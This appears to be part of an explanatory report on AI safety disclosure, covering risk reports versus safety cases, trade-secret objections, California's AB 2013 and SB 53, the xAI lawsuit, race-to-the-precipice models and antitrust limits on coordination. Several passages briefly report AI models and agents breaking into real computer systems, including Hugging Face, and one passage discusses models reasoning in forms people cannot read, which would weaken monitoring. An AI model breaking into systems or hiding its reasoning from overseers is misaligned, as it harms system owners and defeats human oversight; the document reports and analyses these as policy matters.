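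A law can require firms to run tests as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should make them disclose it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

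A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps. According to Stelling and colleagues, most safety frameworks score close to zero on plans for finding risks that nobody has thought of yet. Regulators would probably find it no easier to write tests for such risks into law. A company could also run a required test half-heartedly. Still, required tests would stop developers from ignoring the best-known dangers, and customers could compare the results if every developer had to run the same tests.

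### Risk reports or safety cases?

The kind of document a company has to write may also affect how hard it looks for problems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers risk reports to safety cases, in which a company argues that its system is safe. He thinks writing a safety case pushes researchers to act as advocates, especially because the company would very likely carry on even without a good case, so they would have to make a weak one look as strong as possible.

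In Greenblatt's version of a risk report, a company would describe its safety incidents, its failures to follow its own policies, and the dangers it lacks the evidence to rule out. The report would also include interviews with employees. It would not have to state how high the risk is, as long as it gave readers all the important evidence they needed to judge for themselves.

Greenblatt himself gives the main counterargument, which is that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and a risk report seems to excuse them from doing so. Evidence about new dangers will be scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid looking for it. People may demand a pause if the public conclusion is that a company cannot argue that its models are safe, but the company will carry on if the conclusion is that nobody has found compelling evidence of risk.

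He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but he expects that they would just publish bad safety cases. He also doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead anyone to stop them. His compromise is to include a safety case in the risk report and let others criticise it. Anthropic's risk report already does something like this by listing possible errors in its own argument.

The usefulness of a safety case depends on who reads it. One commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that safety cases would be different if someone actually evaluated them and could stop the research. A regulator with that power could reject a weak case, which would give the company a reason to find better evidence. Customers and investors have no such power, and they would learn more from a list of the developer's known problems than from its best argument that there are none.

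Risk reports are subject to the incentive that Polinsky and Shavell describe. Greenblatt would ideally like outsiders to work inside the company and write the report, but he admits that staff might then share less with each other for fear that anything they wrote down would appear in the report.

### Are companies punished for being candid?

Companies in the OECD's reporting scheme objected to rankings partly because rankings could penalise honesty. The Future of Life Institute's index contains a small example. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its own use of its models, and it said the testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then advised OpenAI to assess the risks before broad internal use. None of the other eight companies received that advice, although some may have done the same thing or worse.

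The penalty was mild, since the institute still named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F in that area because they had published so little. Wang and colleagues also gave a company no credit on any question it had not publicly answered. Graders who treat silence this way reward a company for disclosing even fairly bad news. Newspapers and politicians usually don't, because an admission gives them more to discuss than silence does.

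Clear cases of serious punishment for candour are hard to find, since a company that admits a failure may deserve criticism for the failure itself. When Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems, a member of Congress sent it further questions. He would have had even more reason to ask them if someone else had revealed the break-ins.

A company deciding whether to admit a problem has to consider the chance of being found out. Suppose an admission costs it 10 in lost business and legal trouble, while being found out later costs 30. Staying silent then costs less on average if the chance of being found out is below one in three. That chance is not always small, since Google kept quiet about its model's break-ins for about seven weeks before a newspaper asked.

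False claims are more likely to be discovered when employees can safely report problems. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. It criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

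## Does disclosing safety practices hurt the company that does it?

A company that admits a failure may get bad press, but AI developers and their trade groups complain more about what rivals would learn. A *proprietary cost* is economists' term for the loss a firm suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. For AI developers, this cost is probably small for much of what investors and users want to know, such as test results, but it is larger for some technical details that rival engineers want, such as how a safeguard works.

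### What companies say they would lose

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has put the objection most forcefully. It is suing to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In a motion filed in January 2026, xAI told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection and "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, xAI argued, and the state would make them share the results without compensation.

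Google signed the EU's Code of Practice despite a similar concern. It warned that requirements that "expose trade secrets" could chill model development in Europe.

American trade groups have mostly objected to whole bills. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, told California senators that SB 1047 would "limit competition and slow innovation". That bill went well beyond disclosure, so the letter is weak evidence of the association's view of transparency alone. But according to a California Assembly analysis, the association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed SB 53, the narrower law on frontier developers that California passed in 2025. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed it too. Anthropic, which already published most of what the bill required, supported it.

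The objection is stronger for safety documents than these letters suggest. A developer that publishes nothing can still read what its rivals disclose. When Anthropic admitted its training error with Claude Mythos Preview, its rivals learned something about how it trains models. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, rivals learned roughly what an unreleased model could do. A list of known weaknesses also helps attackers and competitors' sales staff.

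Safety documents also take time to prepare. Suppose 20 people, who each cost $1 million a year, spend four weeks on a report. That costs about $1.5 million, which is little for a frontier developer. But if the company delays a model's release until the report is ready, and the model would earn $1 billion a month, each week of delay costs about $230 million in sales. A company can avoid the delay by publishing the report after the release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but then the first customers have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the report.

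In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both the "competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. Yet OpenAI also published a long system card for GPT-4, with examples of dangerous answers that testers had obtained from an early version. It evidently thought it could disclose a good deal about the model's dangers without revealing how it had built the model.

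### What would a rival learn?

Suppose a rival's model has a fault with four plausible remedies, only one of which works. Each takes a month and $20 million to try. On average, the rival will need two and a half attempts and spend $50 million.

If a developer names the remedy that worked, its rival saves $30 million and six weeks. If it names only one remedy that failed, the rival still saves $10 million and two weeks. If it publishes only how often its model failed before and after the repair, the rival learns that a remedy exists but still has to find it. Customers and investors learn most of what they need from those two failure rates.

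The ratings in this table are rough judgements. The second column covers only how far the information would help a rival compete.

| Information | Value to rivals | Value to investors and users | Danger if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test results | Low to medium | High, if comparable | Usually low |
| Danger thresholds | Low | Medium | Low |
| Safeguard design | Medium to high | Low | High |
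| Causes of incidents | Medium | High | High until repaired |
| Internal use of unreleased models | High | High for investors, lower for users | Medium |
| Share of computing power spent on safety | Low | Medium to high | Very low |
| Training methods that make a model safer | High | Low | Medium |

Thresholds are cheap to publish because the leading frameworks are already so alike that there is little left to copy.

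Of the disclosures in the table, the share of computing power spent on safety may offer the best balance of benefit and risk. The figure Anthropic disclosed is of very little use to a rival that doesn't know the company's total computing power, and of no use to an attacker. An investor could track the share from year to year, or compare it with another company's if both counted the same things as safety work.

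Disclosing how a safeguard works can hurt the company because those details are more useful to attackers and competitors than to customers. A hospital mostly wants to know how often a filter fails, which the company can report without revealing the design to attackers. A competitor that learned the design of a good filter could copy it and save months of research.

It is harder to say whether publishing test results hurts a company. Rivals learn little from a pass rate, but they can use a detailed account of a model's hacking ability to judge how good it is at programming. Developers often advertise their models' abilities anyway, so rivals would probably most like to see results for unannounced models.

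Unreleased models are the hardest case. Staff may use one for months before customers hear of it, and rivals would want to know what it can do and when it will go on sale. It may also be the company's most dangerous system, with fewer safeguards than the models it sells. Reporting after release harms the company much less, because much of the information's competitive value is gone by then, but it is too late for anyone who could have acted on the danger earlier.

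### The California Report's reply

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the best-known reply to the objection that disclosure reveals trade secrets. They argue that a developer loses little or nothing by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive commercial information to the government instead, as long as the government keeps it secure.

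Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure costs developers little, because they already produce much of this information for their own use and mainly have to share it. That is largely true of test results, though lawyers and security staff still have to check a document before the company publishes it.

Both arguments rely on the idea of a Pareto frontier, the point where improving one thing makes another worse. Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" that AI companies have not reached it, because the technology and its norms are immature. If so, companies could disclose more without giving up any secrecy that matters. This is plausible, since rivals in the same market disclose very different amounts, but it is a judgement, and nobody has measured the trade-off.

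The reply also depends on someone knowing what competitors know. A developer cannot see its rivals' internal work, so it may in good faith keep secret a method that they have all already discovered. It may also exaggerate, and economists have long suspected that some firms complain about lost secrets when they really want to avoid embarrassment.

One way to test whether disclosure would hurt a company is to check whether its competitors have published the same kind of information. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted the kind of training-data summaries that xAI is fighting in court, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. xAI could still have something to lose, because its data could be unusual or the other summaries could be vague. But it should then be able to explain how its data differ, at least privately to a judge. A regulator could ask for the same explanation from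 any developer that wants to keep part of a safety document secret.

The reply that competitors already know the disclosed information works well for investors and users, who may know far less than rival engineers do. Its larger weakness is that it does not help with peer learning, because a lesson is useful to other developers only if they do not already know it. A developer that publishes such a lesson has to accept some proprietary cost or get something in return, as in the closed exchanges described earlier.

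Bommasani and colleagues want oversight of models used inside companies as well as released ones, and they point out that biosecurity rules cover research whether or not anyone releases the results. But rivals generally do not know about unreleased models, so publishing only what rivals already know would reveal little about them. The remaining option is to tell the government.

According to the California Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement in SB 53 to publish risk assessments of models that developers use internally, and instead had developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials may be able to act on these summaries, but investors, users and other developers cannot read them. Confidential reporting can therefore make companies more accountable, but it does not help developers learn from each other, investors assess companies or users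 choose between products.

A government office that holds confidential assessments from every frontier developer would also be an attractive target for spies, so the security condition is hard to meet.

### Does compulsory disclosure reduce innovation?

The best evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from ordinary European companies. The EU requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, including a report on business risks, research and strategy. Each country can let smaller private companies publish much less, and countries set different size limits for this exemption. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used those differences to compare industries in up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018.

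They took the typical mix of firm sizes in each industry across Europe and calculated what share of those firms would have to report under each country's rules. Within an industry, that share differed between countries only because the rules differed. They could not simply compare industries with many large firms to industries with few, because firm size may itself affect innovation.

When 10% more of the firms in an industry had to report, the share of firms that innovated was about 5% lower (for example, about 38% instead of 40%). The average firm also spent less on innovation. Total spending in the industry did not fall, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spent more.

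Breuer and colleagues also looked at Germany, which had such a rule but barely enforced it until 2007. After enforcement began, fewer firms innovated in the places and industries where more firms had to report. Total innovation spending in these local markets fell too, mainly in niches with only one or two firms. A small manufacturer may keep a profitable niche to itself only because bigger companies do not know how profitable it is.

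These results support the objection. Firms that had to report earned lower profit margins and sold fewer products that were new to their market, as one would expect if competitors had learned what was profitable. Reporting also seemed to make it easier for firms to raise money, which fits the argument about investors, but not enough to make up for the loss of secrecy.

The effect is probably weaker for frontier AI developers. Competitors can learn from a firm's accounts which markets are profitable, but every technology company already knows that AI can be, and a safety framework reveals little about profit. The largest European firms had to report regardless of the local threshold, so the study mainly shows what happens when smaller firms start reporting. Breuer and colleagues say this may partly explain their result. They also counted an innovation if it was new to the firm, even if a competitor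 had sold the same thing for years.

Evidence from patents suggests that disclosure doesn't discourage companies from investing in research. The United States used to keep patent applications secret until it granted the patent. A law passed in 1999 made most applications public 18 months after filing, about two years sooner than before for a typical patent. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) found that after the change, inventors cited American patents more often and sooner. They also abandoned fewer applications, a sign that they were duplicating less of each other's work. Listed companies more exposed to the change increased their research spending.

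Patents are a favourable case, though, because an inventor who publishes an application may win the right to stop others from using the invention. A developer that describes a new safeguard in a system card gets no such protection from the card itself. Krieger's study of drug companies is a closer comparison in one respect, because those companies had to reveal their failures and got nothing in return, while their competitors saved money.

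In all three cases, other firms used what a company disclosed. The cases differ mainly in what the disclosing firm kept. The small European firms lost a niche they had kept secret, the inventors could still get a patent, and the drug companies revealed that a product had already failed. An AI company that reports a failed safeguard is much like the drug companies, while one that reveals an unusually effective training method is closer to the small European firms.

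### Can a state make a company publish?

The dispute over training data has become the main court test of the trade-secret objection for AI. A court's reasoning about training data could affect laws on safety documents, even though training data are not themselves a safety practice.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers generative AI systems (those that produce text, images and the like) that Californians can use. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including the sources, the number and types of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. They do not have to publish the training data, model weights or system design. The state attorney general has to enforce AB 2013 through a general law on unfair competition.

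xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit Against State of California*, whose publisher is supporting California in the case. The company made three constitutional arguments:

- the state would be taking its trade secrets, which are property, without paying for them;
- the state would be forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment;
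- the law is too vague for a developer to know what it must publish.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq, he accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret but found xAI's claims too general, because the company had described the industry instead of showing how its own data differed from its competitors'. xAI can still try to prove its claim later. The claim matters because a company can't make a secret confidential again after publishing it, even if it wins the case.

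On free speech, the judge's reasoning resembles the argument from user choice. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or another. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts of the reasoning.

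xAI doubted that its secrets would be "of any value to consumers at all". The judge replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, for instance to check whether a model had learned from medical data. But he left room for xAI to show that broad summaries are not much use in practice, and thought it had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech. To suspend the law, it had to show that it was likely to win.

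xAI is not contradicting itself when it says that a summary is valuable to rivals and useless to customers, since engineers can often use details that customers cannot. But the less detail a summary contains, the harder it is to believe that rivals will gain much from it. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label. A label tells shoppers what is in a cake without telling another baker how to make it.

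The same lack of detail limits the benefit of disclosure. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may learn only where a dataset came from and when xAI collected it.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of the law, which argues that courts should be lenient towards rules requiring accurate facts about commercial products. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by November 28. Even a ruling for California would settle only whether it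 can enforce the law against xAI for now.

Another Ninth Circuit ruling, on November 9, may matter more for safety documents. The judges voted two to one to let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. They found that the state probably could not make companies report the financial risks they face from climate change, because these reports call for predictive and subjective judgements. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* notes that further appeals are possible.

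If courts treat AI in the same way, a state could more safely require a developer to publish the number of tests its model failed than to give its opinion of the chance of a catastrophe. A compulsory version of Greenblatt's risk report, which lists incidents and broken policies, might therefore survive a challenge more easily than a compulsory safety case. The judges also rejected a duty to report emissions from suppliers and customers, because these had too little to do with the company's own operations and sales. A developer might make the same objection to reporting harm its customers do with its model, although it supplies the model.

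These free-speech arguments don't apply to voluntary disclosure, and companies outside the United States face different law. Google, for example, complained about trade secrets and delay when it objected to the EU code.

### Does a rule for everyone remove the disadvantage?

In the earlier example of five competing developers, a company lost if it was the only one to write a report but gained if all five did, so a rule requiring all five to write one would remove the disadvantage.

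The companies in that example each had one equally useful lesson to share. Suppose instead that a careful developer has ten lessons to publish and its only rival has two. Each lesson is worth 3 to the company that reads it and costs its publisher 2 in lost business. The careful developer loses 20 from its own reports and gains 6 from its rival's, leaving it 14 worse off, while the rival is 26 better off. Together they gain 12, but the developer that did most of the safety research loses. It would accept the rule willingly only if customers and investors rewarded it by more than 14, or if it got something in return for what it published.

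A common rule also has to require companies to be similarly open. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' safety plans, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly. One developer can describe its tests in detail while another complies with a few vague pages and learns more than it reveals. The more open developer then still faces much of the disadvantage of voluntary disclosure.

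Some competitors, such as a foreign developer that sells nothing in California, will always be outside the rule but can still read what American companies publish there. AB 2013 reduces this problem by applying to any system that Californians can use, wherever its developer is based, but the state may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or money in the United States.

SB 53 seems to add only a modest burden for the largest American developers. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things". The companies were less sure how to protect their trade secrets while complying. A rule that mostly requires what companies already do adds little burden, but it also gives readers little new information, except from a company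 that would otherwise have stopped publishing.

### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

Disclosure takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue, because the cost of a safety document does not shrink in proportion to sales. If a year's documents cost $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 10%, which may be more than its entire profit.

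The start-up may also have more to lose from each disclosure. A frontier developer has thousands of staff, a famous brand and enormous data centres, so it can survive rivals copying one of its techniques, while a small company may have no other advantage. Breuer and colleagues found the same pattern among European firms, where smaller companies cut back on innovation and larger ones expanded.

Trade groups often raise this concern on behalf of small companies. In 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned Newsom that SB 1047 would deter small businesses and start-ups from building on open-source models. Large companies have their own reasons to oppose regulation, so their trade groups are not neutral, but fixed costs are still a real problem. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against burdensome rules that favour established companies.

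The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. SB 53 covers only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework. Ordinary start-ups therefore have no obligations under it. AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, but it requires much less. A small company that kept good records can probably write the required summary of its training data in a few days.

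Small companies also use safety disclosures. Most build products on a larger developer's model and cannot test it thoroughly themselves. A start-up that sells a medical assistant built on Claude or GPT needs to know where the model fails, but it lacks a hospital chain's power to demand that information privately. A rule requiring only large developers to publish their safety practices could therefore help small companies compete.

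Incident reports suit small companies better than regular risk reports do, because a company has to write one only when something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking for more detail when the harm is more serious. A start-up could then report a minor fault on a short form, while a developer whose model broke into a bank's computers would have to file a detailed report.

An exemption based on revenue carries a risk, because a company's sales are a poor guide to the harm its model could do. A ten-person company could adapt a powerful open model for biology and earn almost nothing in its first year. It could hardly afford to produce a risk report as long as Anthropic's, but it could tell its customers whether it had tested the model for help with pathogens and what it found.

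## Could more openness speed up the race between developers or help them collude?

A developer that loses a secret to a rival is worse off, but competition as a whole may benefit. If OpenAI copies a filter that Anthropic has described, Anthropic loses an advantage, but customers can choose between two well-protected models. Disclosure does wider damage only if it changes how the companies compete. Rivals who can see how close they are may cut testing to get ahead, or they may use what they know about each other to stop competing, so that customers pay more and wait longer for better products. Because the first risk is too much competition and the second is too little, a disclosure that reduces one may increase the other.

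### How knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.

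Only the winner's caution affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them, so when e is 1, losing is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, and µ is 2. If each team knows the other's capability, the weaker team drops all its precautions, since it has nothing to lose, and scores 1.4. The leader can then set its safety level no higher than 0.2 without falling behind, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half that capability. The leader then chooses 0.8 and still wins, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

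Knowing a rival's capability can reduce risk when the teams are far apart. If the weaker team's capability is 0.4, a leader that knows this can take every precaution and still win, while one that doesn't runs the same 20% risk as before.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
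|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% | 67% |

In the first case, publishing capabilities raises the danger from 33% to 42%. In the second, where the teams dislike each other less and capability matters less, publishing lowers the danger from 56% to 42%. With five bitter rivals, publishing makes almost no difference, because having that many teams already makes the race very dangerous.

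In this model, complete ignorance is never the more dangerous option, but frontier developers can't return to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to it, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now sell their AI systems, so a rival can test a new one on the day it comes out. Rivals therefore learn most from safety documents that describe systems not yet on sale.

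### What if luck also matters?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They wrote about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

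e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so a state that cuts corners gains little chance of winning, and even two close rivals take more care.

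The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, everyone could see what it had achieved. The United States sped up its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because both governments had many other reasons for what they did.

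It is hard to say how decisive a small lead is in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be decisive (a high m) when a technology improves on an existing one and researchers know what works, which describes much of frontier AI. But several developers sell competing models, and a company that comes second still earns billions. A small lead would become much more decisive if a developer could use its model to build the next one faster than anyone else.

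Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser can cause a disaster. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, because the other side's mistakes can still cause a disaster. If enmity is 1 and both sides' precautions count equally, this can halve the level of safety each side chooses. This version fits AI better than the first, since a developer in second place can also lose control of a model.

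### Is it different to know that a rival is careful?

Both models vary what the teams know about each other's capabilities. They assume that each team correctly predicts how much its rivals will spend on safety, which real developers can't do.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend two extra months on testing. If both do, each gets a payoff of 10, and if neither does, each gets 4. If only one does, it loses customers to its rival and gets 1, while the rival gets 8. Testing is then the better choice for a developer only if the chance that the other will test is above 60%. If each puts that chance at 50%, both will skip the extra testing. Credible reports on how long each developer tests its models could therefore make both more careful without revealing what the models can do.

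But reassurance works only on companies that prefer caution when others are cautious. If being the only one to rush out a model were worth 12 instead of 8, a developer that knew its rival was testing would rush. Disclosure can also spread carelessness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reserved the right to relax some protections if a rival proceeds without comparable ones, so evidence that one company is cutting corners gives the others an excuse to do the same.

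The two kinds of information are also hard to separate. OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on Astra after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. A rival that heard about the pause learned that OpenAI was taking the problem seriously. The rival also learned that it had some time for testing or catching up.

Telling companies how dangerous the technology is may slow the race less than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals rush to release a system however large the possible catastrophe is. A company that is certain a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not, so it compares only the profits from coming first and second. A frightening risk report would not slow that company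 down, but proof that its rivals were waiting might.

A leader could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In the model, this sometimes prevents a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making weapons. An AI version would need a similar way to check that the country that is behind kept its promise.

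### Would there be a race if nothing were secret?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in its AI 2040 transparency plan (2026) that openness would give AI companies much less reason to race. According to the plan, a company's main advantage is its secret algorithms, the methods that let it build a better model from the same computing power. If every rival could read a new algorithm as soon as a company discovered it, the discovery would bring no lasting advantage.

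Its best example concerns the written reasoning that lets developers monitor a model. A company may suspect that models would improve if they reasoned in a form that people can't read. Today each company has a reason to investigate this in case a rival develops the method first. If all research were public, everyone would see if a rival made a serious attempt, so nobody would need to start early. A company that did start would give up some ability to monitor its models for a method that competitors could copy at once.

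The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and can inspect each other's data centres. It compares three ways of handling research under such an agreement, with a very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

- **total research transparency (about 67%):** the public can see nearly all algorithms, code and experiments, but model weights and some training data stay inside the data centres;
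- **filtered transparency (about 47%):** researchers work on secure sites and auditors release redacted reports, but staff can go home and may take ideas with them;
- **algorithmic security (about 14%):** researchers and auditors stay on the site and can't communicate with anyone outside.

The AI Futures Project prefers the first, mainly because outside experts could then check whether companies and governments were making good decisions. It acknowledges that secret projects elsewhere would get most of the new algorithms, that leading AI companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan, and that companies might avoid research that could make their models look bad. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that a duty to publish can discourage testing.

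In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Total transparency, which includes sharing algorithms, reduces the lead, and on its own this makes the race more dangerous. If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and enmity stays at 1, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1. But sharing also lowers enmity, because losing is less bad when the loser gets the winner's methods. If enmity falls to 0.1 as well, safety rises to 1 and the leader can take every precaution. Total transparency therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

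That may not happen. The AI Futures Project itself guesses that about a third of algorithmic progress would stay secret, partly because some of it lies in large datasets. Companies could also keep competing for chips and customers. The plan relies on governments to limit the pace of progress directly and treats openness as a second layer of protection.

The argument also gives little support to the kinds of disclosure developers make now. Rivals can learn from a system card how close they are, but the card barely reduces the value of a secret algorithm, so the winner would still gain about as much. That combination is dangerous in the race models.

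### When does sharing information become collusion?

The other worry is that companies that know enough about each other will compete too little. Suppose two developers each plan to release a better model in March because they fear that the other will. If they privately tell each other that neither can be ready before June, both can delay. They may use the extra three months for testing, but customers may be worse off because both companies can keep charging full price for their old models.

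American and European law both forbid agreements between rivals that restrict competition, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how the European rule applies to 14 kinds of cooperation on AI. The rule can cover any foreign company with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Companies may also face private claims for damages, such as a £14 billion British claim against Mastercard.

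Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully designed cooperation on safety should not raise serious concerns. They note that sharing information about incidents and setting safety benchmarks can benefit every company involved. Article 101(3) also exempts some agreements whose benefits make up for the restriction of competition.

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a safety motive probably would not make it legal. They contrast this with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

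Safety has failed before as a defence for limiting competition. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers, and an industry is not allowed to decide otherwise.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical warnings from discussions of business decisions. The ratings below use that distinction, but each case would depend on its facts.

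| What rivals share or agree | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Ways round a safeguard, signs of an attack, incident reports, defences | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Joint tests and safety research | Usually low, if each company decides alone what to release |
| Common safety standards | Medium, higher if they keep out competitors |
| Abilities of unreleased models, planned spending on training | High |
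| Release dates, limits on computing power, a joint slowdown | Very high |

Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share belongs in the first row. Information about dangerous capabilities is harder to place, because rivals can also use it to judge how good an unreleased model is.

A safety standard can exclude a competitor even if the people who set it mean well. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of the large developers, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. A standard would be easier to defend if an independent body set it and small companies had cheaper ways to comply.

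Companies can also break the law by agreeing to be no safer than required. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* describes how the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to make them cleaner than the law required. If AI developers agreed to publish only the legal minimum, or to stop at a common level of testing, customers could no longer reward a developer for doing more.

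Published safety reports carry less risk of collusion than private exchanges, because customers can read them too and each company normally decides for itself what to say. A law that makes every developer publish the same kinds of results does not require them to agree on anything. The risk grows if a company uses public statements to negotiate, for example by announcing that it will delay a model if its rivals delay theirs.

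### What have the authorities said since the calls to slow down?

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, which could include limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI. Third, governments would extend the arrangement to the rest of the world.

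Every step after the first involves coordination between competitors. For the second step, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

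Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He feared that both would protect those companies from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made much the same complaint.

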